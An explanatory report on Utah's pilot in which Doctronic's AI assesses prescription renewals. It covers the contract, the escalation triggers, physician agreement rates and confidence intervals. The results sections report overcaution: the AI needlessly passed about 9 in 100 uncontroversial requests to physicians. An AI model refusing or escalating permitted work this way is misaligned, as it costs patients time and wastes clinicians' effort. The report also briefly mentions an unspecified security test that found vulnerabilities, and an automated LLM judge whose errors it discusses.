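# Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot and its first five months of results

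## What is Utah testing, and who is involved?

In May 2026, Utah's Department of Commerce released the first five months of results from a pilot in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system assesses whether patients should continue taking drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. Doctronic, a health technology company based in New York, built the system. During those five months, a physician had to approve every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

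In the first of the pilot's three phases, a physician must look at each renewal before the AI can send it to a pharmacy. From the second phase, the AI may send a renewal before a physician has looked at it. Seven months in, the pilot was still in Phase One, Fierce Healthcare reported in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Utah Department of Commerce was describing a later phase when it announced the pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) and said Doctronic would become "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills".

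### Refills and renewals

A prescription in the United States is an order from a licensed clinician to a pharmacist. It specifies the drug, the dose, and the number of refills, which are repeat supplies the patient can collect without further action by the clinician. Once the refills run out, a clinician has to give a new authorization, called a renewal.

A doctor might prescribe a patient with high blood pressure a 90-day supply of lisinopril with three refills. The patient can return to the pharmacy three times without contacting the doctor, but needs a renewal after 360 days. Doctronic's AI handles only renewals, though the company, the state and most of the press often call them refills. The difference matters because a refill uses a permission that a clinician has already given, while a renewal grants a new one.

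Pharmacists are often the first to find out that a renewal is due. Patients ask for a refill without realizing that the prescription has expired, and the pharmacist has to chase the prescriber's office while other customers wait. Doctronic described this problem in its proposal to the state, which is part of the contract that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Utah law lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization, for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed, if the patient is currently using the drug and the pharmacy has it on file. The rule excludes controlled substances, which are drugs, such as opioids and many stimulants, whose supply the law restricts because people misuse them.

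According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), renewal requests at a doctor's office usually join a queue, and a covering clinician, who may not be the patient's own doctor, often approves them without looking closely at recent laboratory results or blood pressure readings. The memorandum also concedes that precise national data on how closely clinicians review these requests are limited. Telehealth companies have for years renewed prescriptions for patients whom their clinicians have never treated before and whose earlier records they usually cannot see.

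Each renewal request takes little time, but doctors receive many of them. The Department of Commerce puts renewals at roughly 80% of "all medication activity", although its announcement neither defines the phrase nor gives a source for the figure. According to the headline of a 2024 American Medical Association article cited in Doctronic's proposal, annual prescription refills can save physicians two hours a day. If that is roughly right, renewals take up a good part of the working day that doctors could spend seeing patients.

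Doctronic treats the light review that renewals get in the queue as evidence that the task is routine and that software can take it over. Utah's medical board holds that each renewal calls for a fresh clinical assessment. If the board is right, hurried review is a fault in current practice and a poor standard for the software to meet.

### The company, the state and the medical board

Doctronic has offered its services to the public since September 2023. Its main product is a free chatbot, anonymous by default, that asks people about their symptoms and gives them health information. Users can then pay $39 for a video visit with a licensed physician. The company told Utah that it had physicians in all 50 states and more than 100 in Utah. Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, a physician, founded Doctronic and are its co-chief executives. The company's agreement with the state covers only the renewal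 service, which is separate from the chatbot and video visits.

Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic proposed the pilot to Utah, and Oskowitz said the company chose the state partly because Utah had the "most mature AI sandbox". Doctronic makes the AI and employs the physicians who review its recommendations. The pilot's headline result is those physicians' agreement with the AI. The state has since begun an independent review.

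The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) runs the pilot for the state. The legislature created the Office in 2024 as part of the Department of Commerce. The Office's distinctive power is to negotiate a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which Utah agrees not to enforce specific rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product under monitoring. This arrangement is commonly called a "regulatory sandbox." Zach Boyd, the Office's director, has said that it suits both products whose legal status is unclear and products that clearly break an existing rule. He told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that his interest in the renewal pilot was partly in public health and partly in using the state's health workforce efficiently.

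The Office can grant such an agreement only if the agency that regulates the field also signs it, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescribing, that agency is Utah's Division of Professional Licensing (the licensing division), which enforces the rules on who may practise medicine. It is the third party to the contract, with the Office and Doctronic, and the one that promised to hold back from enforcement.

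The Utah Medical Licensing Board (the medical board) is a panel of physicians and physician assistants that advises the licensing division. It did not sign the agreement and has no power to stop the pilot. Doctronic promised in its proposal to share its performance benchmarking results with the board, but the board's members say they learned of the agreement only after the service went live.

Pharmacists have a smaller role. Doctronic must label each AI-generated renewal as such, and a pharmacist who has doubts about one can send it to a Doctronic physician licensed in Utah.

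The Office has approved other pilots before the end of this one. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Office had added three more health pilots, which could eventually deliver care plans and medication without human review. Doctronic's was the first prescribing pilot, and its results are the obvious place to look for evidence on the others.

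### From signature to first results

Accounts of the pilot give different start dates because they count from different events. Boyd and Pavelle signed the agreement on 23 October 2025, and the last of the three signatures is dated 24 October, when the contract's twelve-month term began. The Utah broadcaster KSL reported in *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* that patients could use the service from December. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026, and many later reports give January as the launch date.

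The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made the same assumption in its letter of 20 April, where it wrote that Utah and Doctronic had entered into the agreement on 6 January. The contract was already more than ten weeks old by 6 January. If anything, the true dates strengthen the board's complaint that nobody consulted it, since the state had from October to December to involve the board before the first patient used the service.

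Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the director of the licensing division, refused the next day. In their reply, which the Department of Commerce published as *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they justified the refusal by saying that a physician was reviewing every decision. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to review the pilot's incoming data with them. The Office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

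The results came out in May. Press reports say they cover the first five months but don't name the months. They are most likely December to April, because five full months from the January announcement would have ended in early June, and Medical Economics had already reported initial results on 27 May in *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

### What the AI may renew

The agreement allows the AI to authorize renewals for Utah residents only, and the software checks that the person is physically in the state. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. A licensed clinician must have originally prescribed the drug, and it must be on the pilot's formulary, the list of drugs the AI may consider. Fierce Healthcare counts 191 entries on the list, while a summary from Stanford University, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), gives 192. Most are common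 treatments for long-term conditions, including blood pressure drugs, diabetes tablets, contraceptives and antidepressants.

The AI may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose, or otherwise alter a treatment plan. It also may not renew controlled substances. Patients can renew the same drug through the service only a limited number of times before seeing a clinician in person or by telehealth.

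Under these limits, the AI assesses only whether a patient should continue a prescription unchanged for up to three months. If it does not recommend renewal on its own, it passes the request to a human physician, a step known as escalation. A renewal can still cause harm by prolonging a mistake, since the patient may already be taking the wrong dose or may have developed a condition that makes the drug dangerous.

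### What patients pay

At launch, Doctronic charged $4 for each renewal. The company said the fee covered the cost of checking identities and retrieving medical records, according to *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (Medical Economics, 2026). If the AI did not clear a request, the patient could have a free video visit with a physician.

The $4 charge fits poorly with the contract. In its proposal, Doctronic promised that users would pay nothing to create an account or verify their identity, and that the company would cover those fees. The discrepancy became much less important in practice when Doctronic later made renewals free.

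The service is free, and the agreement forbids Doctronic to sell users' data or use them for advertising, even in anonymized form, so the company needs another source of income. In January, its executives mentioned insurance coverage or a low-priced annual membership as possibilities. Good results in Utah would also help the company expand. Pavelle has said that he hopes other states will follow Utah, and that the company would like to add more drugs, including injectable ones, once it has shown the system to be safe.

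### What the state hopes to achieve

Utah says it wants to stop people from running out of medicine because no one has signed their renewal. The Department of Commerce expects faster renewals to reduce missed doses, which would in turn reduce avoidable hospital visits and spending. It also wants to free clinicians for work that needs them more.

One reason to try this in Utah is its shortage of primary care. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, according to a 2023 scorecard that the Office cites, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone without a provider may have no doctor to ask for a renewal when a blood pressure prescription expires.

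It is less certain how much a renewal service can reduce missed medication in general. The Office cites estimates that link failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and to between $100 billion and $300 billion in avoidable health spending. Pavelle himself attributes only about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, and he includes patients who cannot afford their medicine in that share. An AI that renews prescriptions can help people who have run out of refills, but not those who cannot afford their medicine or who stop taking it because they dislike the side effects.

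The state said in January that it would track how promptly patients got their medicines and whether they kept taking them, along with safety, patient satisfaction, workflow and cost. It put safety first. About three months after the launch, the Office wrote on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of the outcome measures for later phases. It did have anecdotes from people who mentioned the round-the-clock service and the support in several languages, and from some pharmacists who found the system convenient when a customer's prescription needed a new authorization.

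## How does the AI decide whether to renew a prescription?

Doctronic's AI takes each request through a fixed series of checks, any of which can stop it from recommending a renewal. The checks come from Doctronic's proposal, which is Schedule B of its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The contract requires Doctronic to follow the proposal unless the Office's director approves a change in writing. Parts of the proposal read like a sales pitch and contain few requirements that an outsider could measure. Doctronic's website describes the service the company has built, which seems to differ from the contract in places.

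### Checks before the medical questions

A patient first opens a free account on Doctronic's website. Before the AI discusses the prescription, Doctronic must give its name and contact details and tell the patient that they are dealing with generative AI, software that composes its own replies. It must also explain how it will use and share the patient's data, and how to complain to the Office. The patient must acknowledge all this before continuing.

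Doctronic then has to confirm the patient's identity through an outside company that meets a US government standard for online identity checks. This is meant to stop people from opening several accounts to get several renewals of the same drug. Patients share a selfie and a photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

Under the contract, the patient next submits a photo of the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug, dose and prescribing details from the photo and compares the name on the label with the patient's verified identity. If it cannot match the name or read the prescription, it tells the patient it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support.

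No physician sees the request at that point. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives a different account in its FAQ, which lists a mismatch in the patient's identity or record as one reason to hand a case to a person. A patient whose bottle still shows her maiden name could reach either a doctor or a support inbox, depending on which account is correct.

Once the name matches, the software queries Surescripts, a US network that supplies electronic records of the prescriptions a patient has had filled. It checks for newer prescriptions because the bottle shows only what a clinician had ordered as of the date on its label. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the request must go to a clinician licensed in Utah.

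### The medical interview

The AI then questions the patient in a text chat about eight subjects set by the contract. In the table below, the middle column follows the contract, and the last column gives examples, most of them for the blood pressure drug lisinopril.

| Part of the interview | What the AI must establish | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | The exact drug, dose, frequency and route, such as by mouth | A renewal for the wrong strength, or a patient who takes the drug differently from the label |
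| Indication | The condition that the drug treats | A drug that no longer has a purpose, or a wrong assumption about its purpose (lisinopril also treats heart failure) |
| Efficacy | Whether the drug is still working | Blood pressure that stays high despite the tablets |
| Safety | New side effects, or a change in how the patient responds | A persistent dry cough, or swelling of the face |
| Interactions | All other medicines and supplements | A harmful combination, such as lisinopril with potassium supplements |
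| Clinical status | Changes in long-term conditions, new medical events, and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests | A pregnancy or new kidney disease |
| Allergies | Current allergies and any new sensitivities | A reaction that has appeared since the original prescription |
| Symptoms | Symptoms related to the drug or the condition | Dizziness that the patient has not connected with the tablets |

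The assessment must take place in all three phases of the pilot, as the Utah Department of Commerce confirmed in its April reply to the medical board.

The contract specifies the subjects of the interview but not the wording of the questions, the number of follow-ups, or which answers should raise concern. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed a set list of screening questions for three drugs that reduce blood clotting, with any "yes" sending the request to a physician. It is much easier for a reviewer to check whether the AI followed a list like that than whether it evaluated "efficacy" properly.

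The interview also depends heavily on what patients know and choose to report. David Nau, a professor of pharmacy at Ohio Northern University, pointed out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that the system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can. The AI has to judge whether the drug is working using a reading the patient types in, or without one. A clinician approving the same request from an office queue would not take a reading either, but might find a recent one in the patient's chart.

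### From the decision to the pharmacy

After the interview, the AI applies what the contract calls "evidence-based clinical guidelines" to decide whether a renewal is appropriate. The contract does not identify the guidelines. If the AI finds the renewal appropriate, the prescription goes to the patient's chosen pharmacy, though in Phase One a physician must approve it first. If the AI does not find it appropriate, a physician decides.

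The workflow has no step in which the AI refuses a patient on medical grounds, but Doctronic must report each month how many requests the AI "denied". The Axios reporter's experience suggests that a denial sends the patient to a doctor. When the reporter asked to renew a normally eligible drug in Salt Lake City, the service denied the request and passed the reporter to a video call with a doctor. The reporter had refilled the drug recently and in the end declined the prescription. A request that the AI denies can still end in a renewal if a doctor approves it.

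Every renewal goes out under a licensed physician's name, even when the AI made the decision. The contract requires an AI label, but Doctronic tells pharmacies that a renewal will arrive "just like any other prescription" and that they don't need to do anything special. Both can be true if the label is included in an ordinary electronic prescription. But under the contract, pharmacists are meant to be an extra check on the AI, and a pharmacist who expects nothing unusual may not notice the label.

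Doctronic reports the renewal to Surescripts, so it becomes part of the medication history that other clinicians can look up. The clinician who wrote the original prescription gets no alert. Pavelle said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) that telling them is up to the patient.

### An invented example

Suppose a patient, a hypothetical 61-year-old woman in Cedar City, takes 10 milligrams of lisinopril once a day for high blood pressure and has run out of refills. She opens an account, acknowledges the disclosures, proves her identity and photographs her bottle. The name on the label matches hers. Surescripts shows the same drug at the same dose, and nothing newer.

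In the interview, she confirms that she takes one tablet each morning for blood pressure. Her readings at home are usually about 128 over 78. She has no cough, swelling or dizziness. She also takes atorvastatin for cholesterol, has no allergies or new diagnoses, and had her kidney function and potassium tested in the spring. The AI finds no reason to escalate and recommends a 90-day renewal. Because the pilot is in Phase One, a physician reviews and approves the request before it goes to her pharmacy.

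Now suppose her doctor raised the dose to 20 milligrams two months ago, and she photographs the old bottle by mistake. Surescripts returns the newer prescription, so the contract requires the AI to escalate the request, even if her other answers are reassuring.

Renewing the 10-milligram tablets would halve the dose her doctor chose. But the newer record may not show her current dose either, since her doctor may have advised her to return to the lower dose after the stronger tablets made her dizzy. A physician can ask her which tablets she is taking and why, and contact her doctor if the answer is unclear.

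### Three routes to a physician

Escalation can start with the AI, the patient or the pharmacist. Under the contract, the AI must escalate automatically when:

- a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule;
- the case falls outside established guidelines;
- the AI detects conflicting information;
- the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow;
- the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing complications, or raises some other safety concern.

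Pavelle has added that the system escalates cases when there are signs that a patient is not getting appropriate follow-up care.

Only the trigger for a newer prescription is precise enough for an outsider to predict what the AI should do. The others depend on thresholds and judgements that the contract does not specify. The state set more specific terms for Legion Health, another company with a renewal pilot in Utah, which must escalate immediately if its AI detects suicidal thoughts, severe adverse effects, signs of mania, or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's contract has no comparable list, although its formulary includes antidepressants, for which suicidal thoughts and mania matter just as much. Doctronic's AI may well escalate such cases, but the published terms do not explicitly require it.

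Patients can ask for a physician at any point without giving a reason. Doctronic must present this option clearly throughout the process, so that patients can reach a human "without barriers". In its description of the renewal service, Doctronic does not explain whether someone who asks for human review partway through gets the free video visit offered to patients the AI turns down or pays the usual $39.

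The pharmacist provides the last check and can send a renewal back to Doctronic after the AI and, in Phase One, a physician have accepted the request. This check is useful because the pharmacist may have information that the AI and physician lack, such as what else the patient buys at the counter.

Doctronic has two reasons to prefer that the AI escalate fewer cases. One of its contract's performance measures in Phase One is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, which falls whenever the AI escalates a case. Escalated cases also take up the time of physicians whom Doctronic pays. These reasons do not show that Doctronic has discouraged escalation, but the contract does not fully support the Office's statement that its agreements give a company nothing to gain by escalating less. The Office wants companies to treat escalation as a sign that the system is working.

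### The service Doctronic says it has built

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) lists five steps: a location check, an identity check, the interview, automated safety checks, and transmission to the pharmacy. Doctronic added the location check to the workflow in the contract. It also chose First Data Bank, a commercial drug database, to screen for interactions, allergies, and contraindications, which are conditions that make a drug unsafe for a particular patient. The contract requires the AI to look for harmful interactions but does not specify a database.

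A database is a sensible choice for this job because it should return the same warning whenever someone enters the same two drugs. A language model composes a new answer each time and can overlook a dangerous pair or invent one. The database can only compare the drugs entered into it, so a supplement that the patient forgets to mention will not produce a warning. Doctronic does not explain how serious a warning has to be before the AI escalates the request.

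The company's list doesn't include a photograph of the bottle. Neither does Doctronic's *Prescription refills without the wait*, where the patient selects a drug and the company verifies the prescription "instantly". Axios also described a site that lists the patient's medications and whether refills are available. Doctronic may still ask for photographs in some cases. But if the service now starts from pharmacy records, the check in the invented example works differently. The woman from Cedar City could select her 20-milligram prescription on the screen. That would prevent her mistake with the bottle, because no old label would conflict with the record. If her doctor had since told her to return to 10 milligrams, though, only her answers in the interview would reveal it.

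Doctronic's account of human review is also confusing. In the July 2026 version of its program page, the company told patients that a physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal". That fits the later phases, but the pilot was still in Phase One, so a patient reading the page that month would have been misled about who was checking the request.

### What is public about the software

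The contract describes Doctronic's product as a "multi-agent" system. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, by Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues at Doctronic (2025), describes more than 100 agents, each with a defined clinical role and built on a large language model (software that has learned to write from vast amounts of text). The agents pass information to one another and together take a patient's history, write a clinical note and propose diagnoses and a treatment plan.

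That paper tested the system on 500 urgent-care visits in March 2025 and did not examine renewals. Doctronic nevertheless cites it on its renewal pages, where it tells patients that clinicians agreed with the AI's treatment plans in 99.2% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-4, not the clinicians, made that judgement. It compared the AI's notes with the clinicians' notes and rated 496 of the 500 pairs of plans as compatible. The clinicians had also received the AI's notes before they saw the patients. The figure is little help in predicting how well the system handles renewal requests, such as one for lisinopril.

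Doctronic has promised the state that it will monitor the renewal service automatically. The system must log every decision point so that a reviewer can trace how it handled a case. Other software checks for replies that depart from medical guidelines and for warning signs, such as a possible medication error or a patient who is getting worse, and sends urgent cases to a physician. A language model also reviews every conversation for quality and safety, an approach known as "LLM as a judge".

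An automated judge can review every conversation, which would be expensive for physicians to do at scale, but it also makes mistakes. In the urgent-care study, a physician reviewed 97 pairs of notes that GPT-4 had labeled as having different main diagnoses, and concluded that the diagnoses were the same in 36 of them. The review covered only these apparent mismatches, so it could not show how often GPT-4 had missed a real disagreement, which is the more dangerous error in a safety check. A judge given only the conversation also cannot detect that a patient has left out a recent hospital stay.

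About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy disclosed that a third party had tried to attack the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that "hard stops" prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorization. Its summary does not describe the attacks, so readers cannot tell whether someone could, for example, get the AI to renew a non-controlled drug that was no longer safe for them.

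### What Doctronic has not disclosed

Neither the contract nor Doctronic's description of the service specifies which language model the agents use, what instructions they follow, what thresholds trigger escalation, or how the system weighs a worrying answer against a clean prescription record. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) found in January that the renewal website did not detail which clinical factors the AI evaluates. The Office may know more than the public, since the contract classifies Doctronic's application as a protected record.

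Companies often keep such details private, partly to protect their products and partly because dishonest patients would know what to type if the threshold were public. In a public experiment, though, this secrecy is a drawback because outside physicians cannot read the decision rules to judge whether they are cautious enough. They have to infer how cautious the rules are from the results.

The system may also change while the state is testing it. Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates to the clinical guidelines and safety settings, and "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes to train the AI. But on its website, the company promises never to use patients' information to train AI models. The two statements may be compatible if Doctronic trains only on summary results, but the company does not explain how it reconciles them. The contract also does not require a return to closer physician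 review after a major update, so a new version could operate under the lighter review that an earlier version had qualified for.

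## What did the first five months of results show?

A data sheet that the Office published in May 2026 is almost the only public evidence of how cautious Doctronic's AI is. It covers how often the AI recommended a renewal, how often it escalated the request instead, and how often physicians agreed with its choice. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget reported the main figures.

### How physicians checked the AI

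When the AI recommended a renewal, one of Doctronic's physicians read the information the AI had gathered and judged whether it justified renewing the drug. If the physician thought so, the case counted as agreement. When the AI escalated a request, the physician judged whether the escalation was necessary.

Agreement in this sense depends on the file the AI put together. If a patient leaves out something important, the AI and the physician may both miss it, and the case will still count as agreement.

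The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that it verifies the key figures in companies' monthly reports, especially the safety figures, but it doesn't explain how.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of requests or patients behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether 2% means 6 of 300 requests or 60 of 3,000. There were probably fewer patients than requests, since Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people came back almost immediately to renew a second drug, and sometimes a third. Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and these may give more detail.

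The reported figures also combine all the drugs on the formulary. Physicians might agree with nearly every recommendation for a common blood pressure tablet and with far fewer for a blood thinner, and the combined rate would not show the difference.

### Results per 100 requests

The percentages in the press reports are easy to misread because they are shares of different totals. Physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew and 69% of its decisions to escalate. The table below converts the percentages into numbers of requests. For example, the AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests, and the first physician to review them agreed with 91% of those, or about 66.

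| What the AI did | What physicians thought | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | The first physician wanted more information, but a second found the renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither physician found the renewal appropriate on the information available | 2 |
| Escalated the request | The physician agreed that it needed escalation | 19 |
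| Escalated the request | The physician thought the AI was overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases when recommendations and escalations are counted together. This is lower than the headline figure of 91% because physicians disagreed with a larger share of escalations than of recommendations.

The AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. Physicians would have cleared a similar number, about 74, assuming that they called an escalation overly cautious when they thought the AI could have recommended renewal. But the AI and the physicians often disagreed about which requests to clear. The AI escalated about 9 that a physician would have cleared, and recommended about 6 that a physician wanted to know more about.

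A needless escalation takes some of the patient's time and a physician's attention, while a mistaken renewal can leave someone on a drug that has become unsafe. During the five months the data sheet covers, a physician could stop a doubtful renewal before it reached the pharmacy. If the AI had been sending renewals on its own, all 72 would have gone out, including the 6 that a physician would have questioned.

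### When physicians wanted more information

The first physician did not accept 9% of the recommendations and instead asked for more information. TechTarget gives confirmatory laboratory results as an example. Neither press account mentions a physician rejecting a recommendation outright because the drug was wrong for the patient.

Such a request might arise for the hypothetical Cedar City woman who takes lisinopril. She told the AI that she had her kidney function and potassium tested in the spring. One physician might accept her answer, while another might want to see the test results, because lisinopril can raise potassium and she may not know that her last potassium result was slightly high. Both could still think she should keep taking the drug.

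When the first physician asked for more information, Doctronic had a second physician review the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that the second physician disagreed with the request in most cases. This fits the table, where the second physician accepted the renewal in about 4 of the 6 disputed cases.

At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. Press accounts mention a second review only for disputed cases. If Doctronic did not also ask a second physician to check the renewals the first approved, the second review could only raise the AI's score. The 91% figure is therefore a better guide to how often one physician would approve the AI's recommendation as it stood.

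Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between 91% and 97% to expected disagreement between reviewers. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that Boyd presented to the medical board, reported that clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other.

If that is right, some of the 9% reflects differences between physicians that would exist without any AI. To show this, Doctronic would need two physicians to judge the same broad set of cases independently, and the slides do not give a rate of agreement between physicians. The press accounts give paired opinions only for the disputed cases, in which the two physicians usually disagreed. Those cases are a poor basis for a general rate of agreement because the first physician had already found a problem with each one.

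About 2 in 100 requests satisfied neither physician. Of the published results, these are the most likely to involve mistaken recommendations, but the physicians may only have thought that the AI had gathered too little information. The press accounts do not specify which drugs these patients took, what information was missing, or whether they got their renewals. These details matter because a missing blood pressure reading for a patient who feels well is much less worrying than a missing kidney test for a patient whose drug can build up in the body when the kidneys fail.

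### Escalations and overcaution

The AI escalated 28% of requests, for reasons including complications and a need for new lab work, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare calls these escalations "denials", although a physician could still renew the prescription. Neither outlet reports how many of the escalated requests ended in a renewal.

Physicians thought the AI was right to escalate in 69% of these cases and overly cautious in the other 31%. TechTarget's wording makes clear that the 69% is a share of cases, but Fierce Healthcare writes that 69% of physicians agreed with the AI.

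Boyd similarly considered the system overly cautious so far and said it often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July. Going by the data sheet, it did this in about 9% of requests.

This overcaution matters relatively little in Phase One, since a physician has to review every request anyway. It would matter more once the AI could send renewals by itself, because each needless escalation would take up physician time that the pilot is supposed to save and make a patient wait for an answer the AI could have given at once.

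Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that, given these results, Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more medications. The Office wrote in the data sheet that overcaution in a new system is "appropriate and welcome". It said reducing overcaution safely would eventually make care easier to get, but "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

There is good reason to loosen the rules slowly, because looser rules would probably also let through some requests that the AI is right to escalate. Suppose that, per 100 requests, Doctronic's changes turned half of the 9 needless escalations and a tenth of the 19 proper ones into recommendations. The AI would then recommend about 78 renewals instead of 72, but the number a physician would question would rise from about 6 to about 8, and the agreement rate would fall from 91% to 89%.

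These proportions are invented, and Doctronic might do better. If many of the needless escalations come from one faulty rule, such as one requiring lab tests that a drug doesn't need, the company could fix that rule without loosening the others. Readers can't tell from the published percentages whether such a rule exists.

### The safety record

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to it. The Office had received two monthly reports from the company by then. Its statement covers a shorter period than the data sheet, and neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget mentions an updated incident count in its coverage of the May results.

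No one reported serious harm, which is reassuring, but three months is a short time to look for it. A patient who received a 90-day renewal in March would still have been taking those tablets in May. Some problems, such as slowly worsening kidney function, can take longer than that to cause symptoms. Someone also has to connect the harm with the renewal and report it. This may not happen if the patient sees their usual doctor, who isn't alerted when Doctronic renews a drug.

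The record also reflects the physicians' work. If the AI recommended a dangerous renewal and a physician caught it, the patient was not harmed and there was no incident to report. A more useful way to learn about the AI itself is to look at cases where it and the physicians disagreed and ask what might have happened if no one had stepped in.

Doctronic analyzed those cases for the Office and rated each one using what the Office calls a "previously published medical risk rating framework". The ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The state's later slides for the medical board describe the risk in disagreement cases as "generally mild".

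The Office's update doesn't name the framework or define these ratings. Medical risk scales usually rate how badly a patient could be hurt, and many also factor in how likely the harm is. On a typical scale, minor harm needs little or no treatment, while moderate harm might need a new drug or a longer hospital stay.

If Doctronic's scale combines severity and likelihood, a "minor" rating could describe either a harmless mistake or one with a small chance of causing serious harm. For example, a patient on a blood thinner might have a small chance of a serious stomach bleed. A scale based only on severity would rate that case as high risk, while a scale that also took likelihood into account might rate it much lower.

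The ratings may also include cases in which the AI was too cautious. The Office says Doctronic analyzed cases where the system and its clinicians disagreed, and a needless escalation is one kind of disagreement. In the five-month results, needless escalations outnumbered the recommendations that physicians questioned by about 9 to 6. Most needless escalations would presumably be rated "no risk", since a physician takes over and the patient loses only some time. If Doctronic included them, a large number of "no risk" ratings would be weak evidence that the AI's more permissive decisions were safe. The Office did not publish the number of cases at each risk level.

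The Office thought the pilot's safeguards largely protected typical users from the vulnerabilities found in the outside security test. It also received some customer support questions unrelated to safety and passed them on to Doctronic. The Office said it needed more time to draw firm conclusions about the system's overall performance.

### Evidence of benefits

The first five months of results suggest that physicians usually accept the AI's recommendations, but they do not yet show that patients miss fewer doses or stay healthier, which were Utah's goals for the service. Medical Economics nevertheless wrote on 27 May that "initial results suggest the program is working."

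In its three-month update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that it and Doctronic had agreed to change the scope of data collection as the pilot progressed. They started with the main safety measures and planned to add economic and public health outcomes later, including effects on particular groups of patients. The Office considers this consistent with the intent of the contract. Starting with safety was reasonable, since there would be little point in measuring the savings from an unsafe service, but it left the Office with only anecdotes about benefits.

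People told the Office that they liked the round-the-clock service, the choice of languages, and the immediate feedback on their requests. However, a physician still had to approve each renewal, and neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reports how long that took. A patient who finished the interview at three in the morning may have had to wait until a physician was on duty.

The Office also heard that the AI sometimes took a more thorough medical history, which is plausible because busy clinicians often approve renewals quickly. Whether the extra questions help depends on how often they uncover a problem that the usual process misses, and the reported results do not include that comparison.

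Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use of the service was "off the charts", but gave no figures. He said older Americans in particular often have several long-term conditions, and that the system handles their prescriptions well because it checks for drug interactions at every renewal. People who return for a second drug presumably found the first renewal convenient, but many might have obtained the same medicine from their usual doctor a few days later. For them, the service would have saved some trouble without preventing a gap in treatment.

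## How much do the agreement rates prove about safety?

Anyone who concludes from the 91% agreement rate that the AI is safe is assuming that the sample was large enough, the agreement was more than luck, the physicians judged independently with the facts they needed, and later patients will resemble the early ones. Some of these assumptions are much weaker than others.

When Utah refused to suspend the pilot in April, it found that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care", according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. But two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its memorandum that the safety of AI renewal in a real-world population "currently cannot be characterized with confidence". Both statements can be true if the April one describes the whole service, with a physician approving every renewal, and the May one describes the AI. Whether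 the state can safely remove the physician depends on how safe the AI is by itself.

### How far chance could move the 91%

The press accounts don't give the number of requests the percentages cover, though the Office should know it because the contract requires Doctronic to report it every month. Suppose there were 250 requests. That is a plausible order of magnitude, since the contract's Phase One lasts for the first 250 patients and the pilot was still in that phase after seven months.

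At the published rates, the AI would have recommended renewal for 180 of the 250 requests, and the first physician would have agreed with about 164 of those recommendations. The 95% confidence interval for this agreement rate, which accounts for chance variation, runs from roughly 86% to 94%. Intervals calculated this way capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. Over a very long run of similar requests, physicians might disagree with as few as 6 or as many as 14 of every 100 renewal recommendations.

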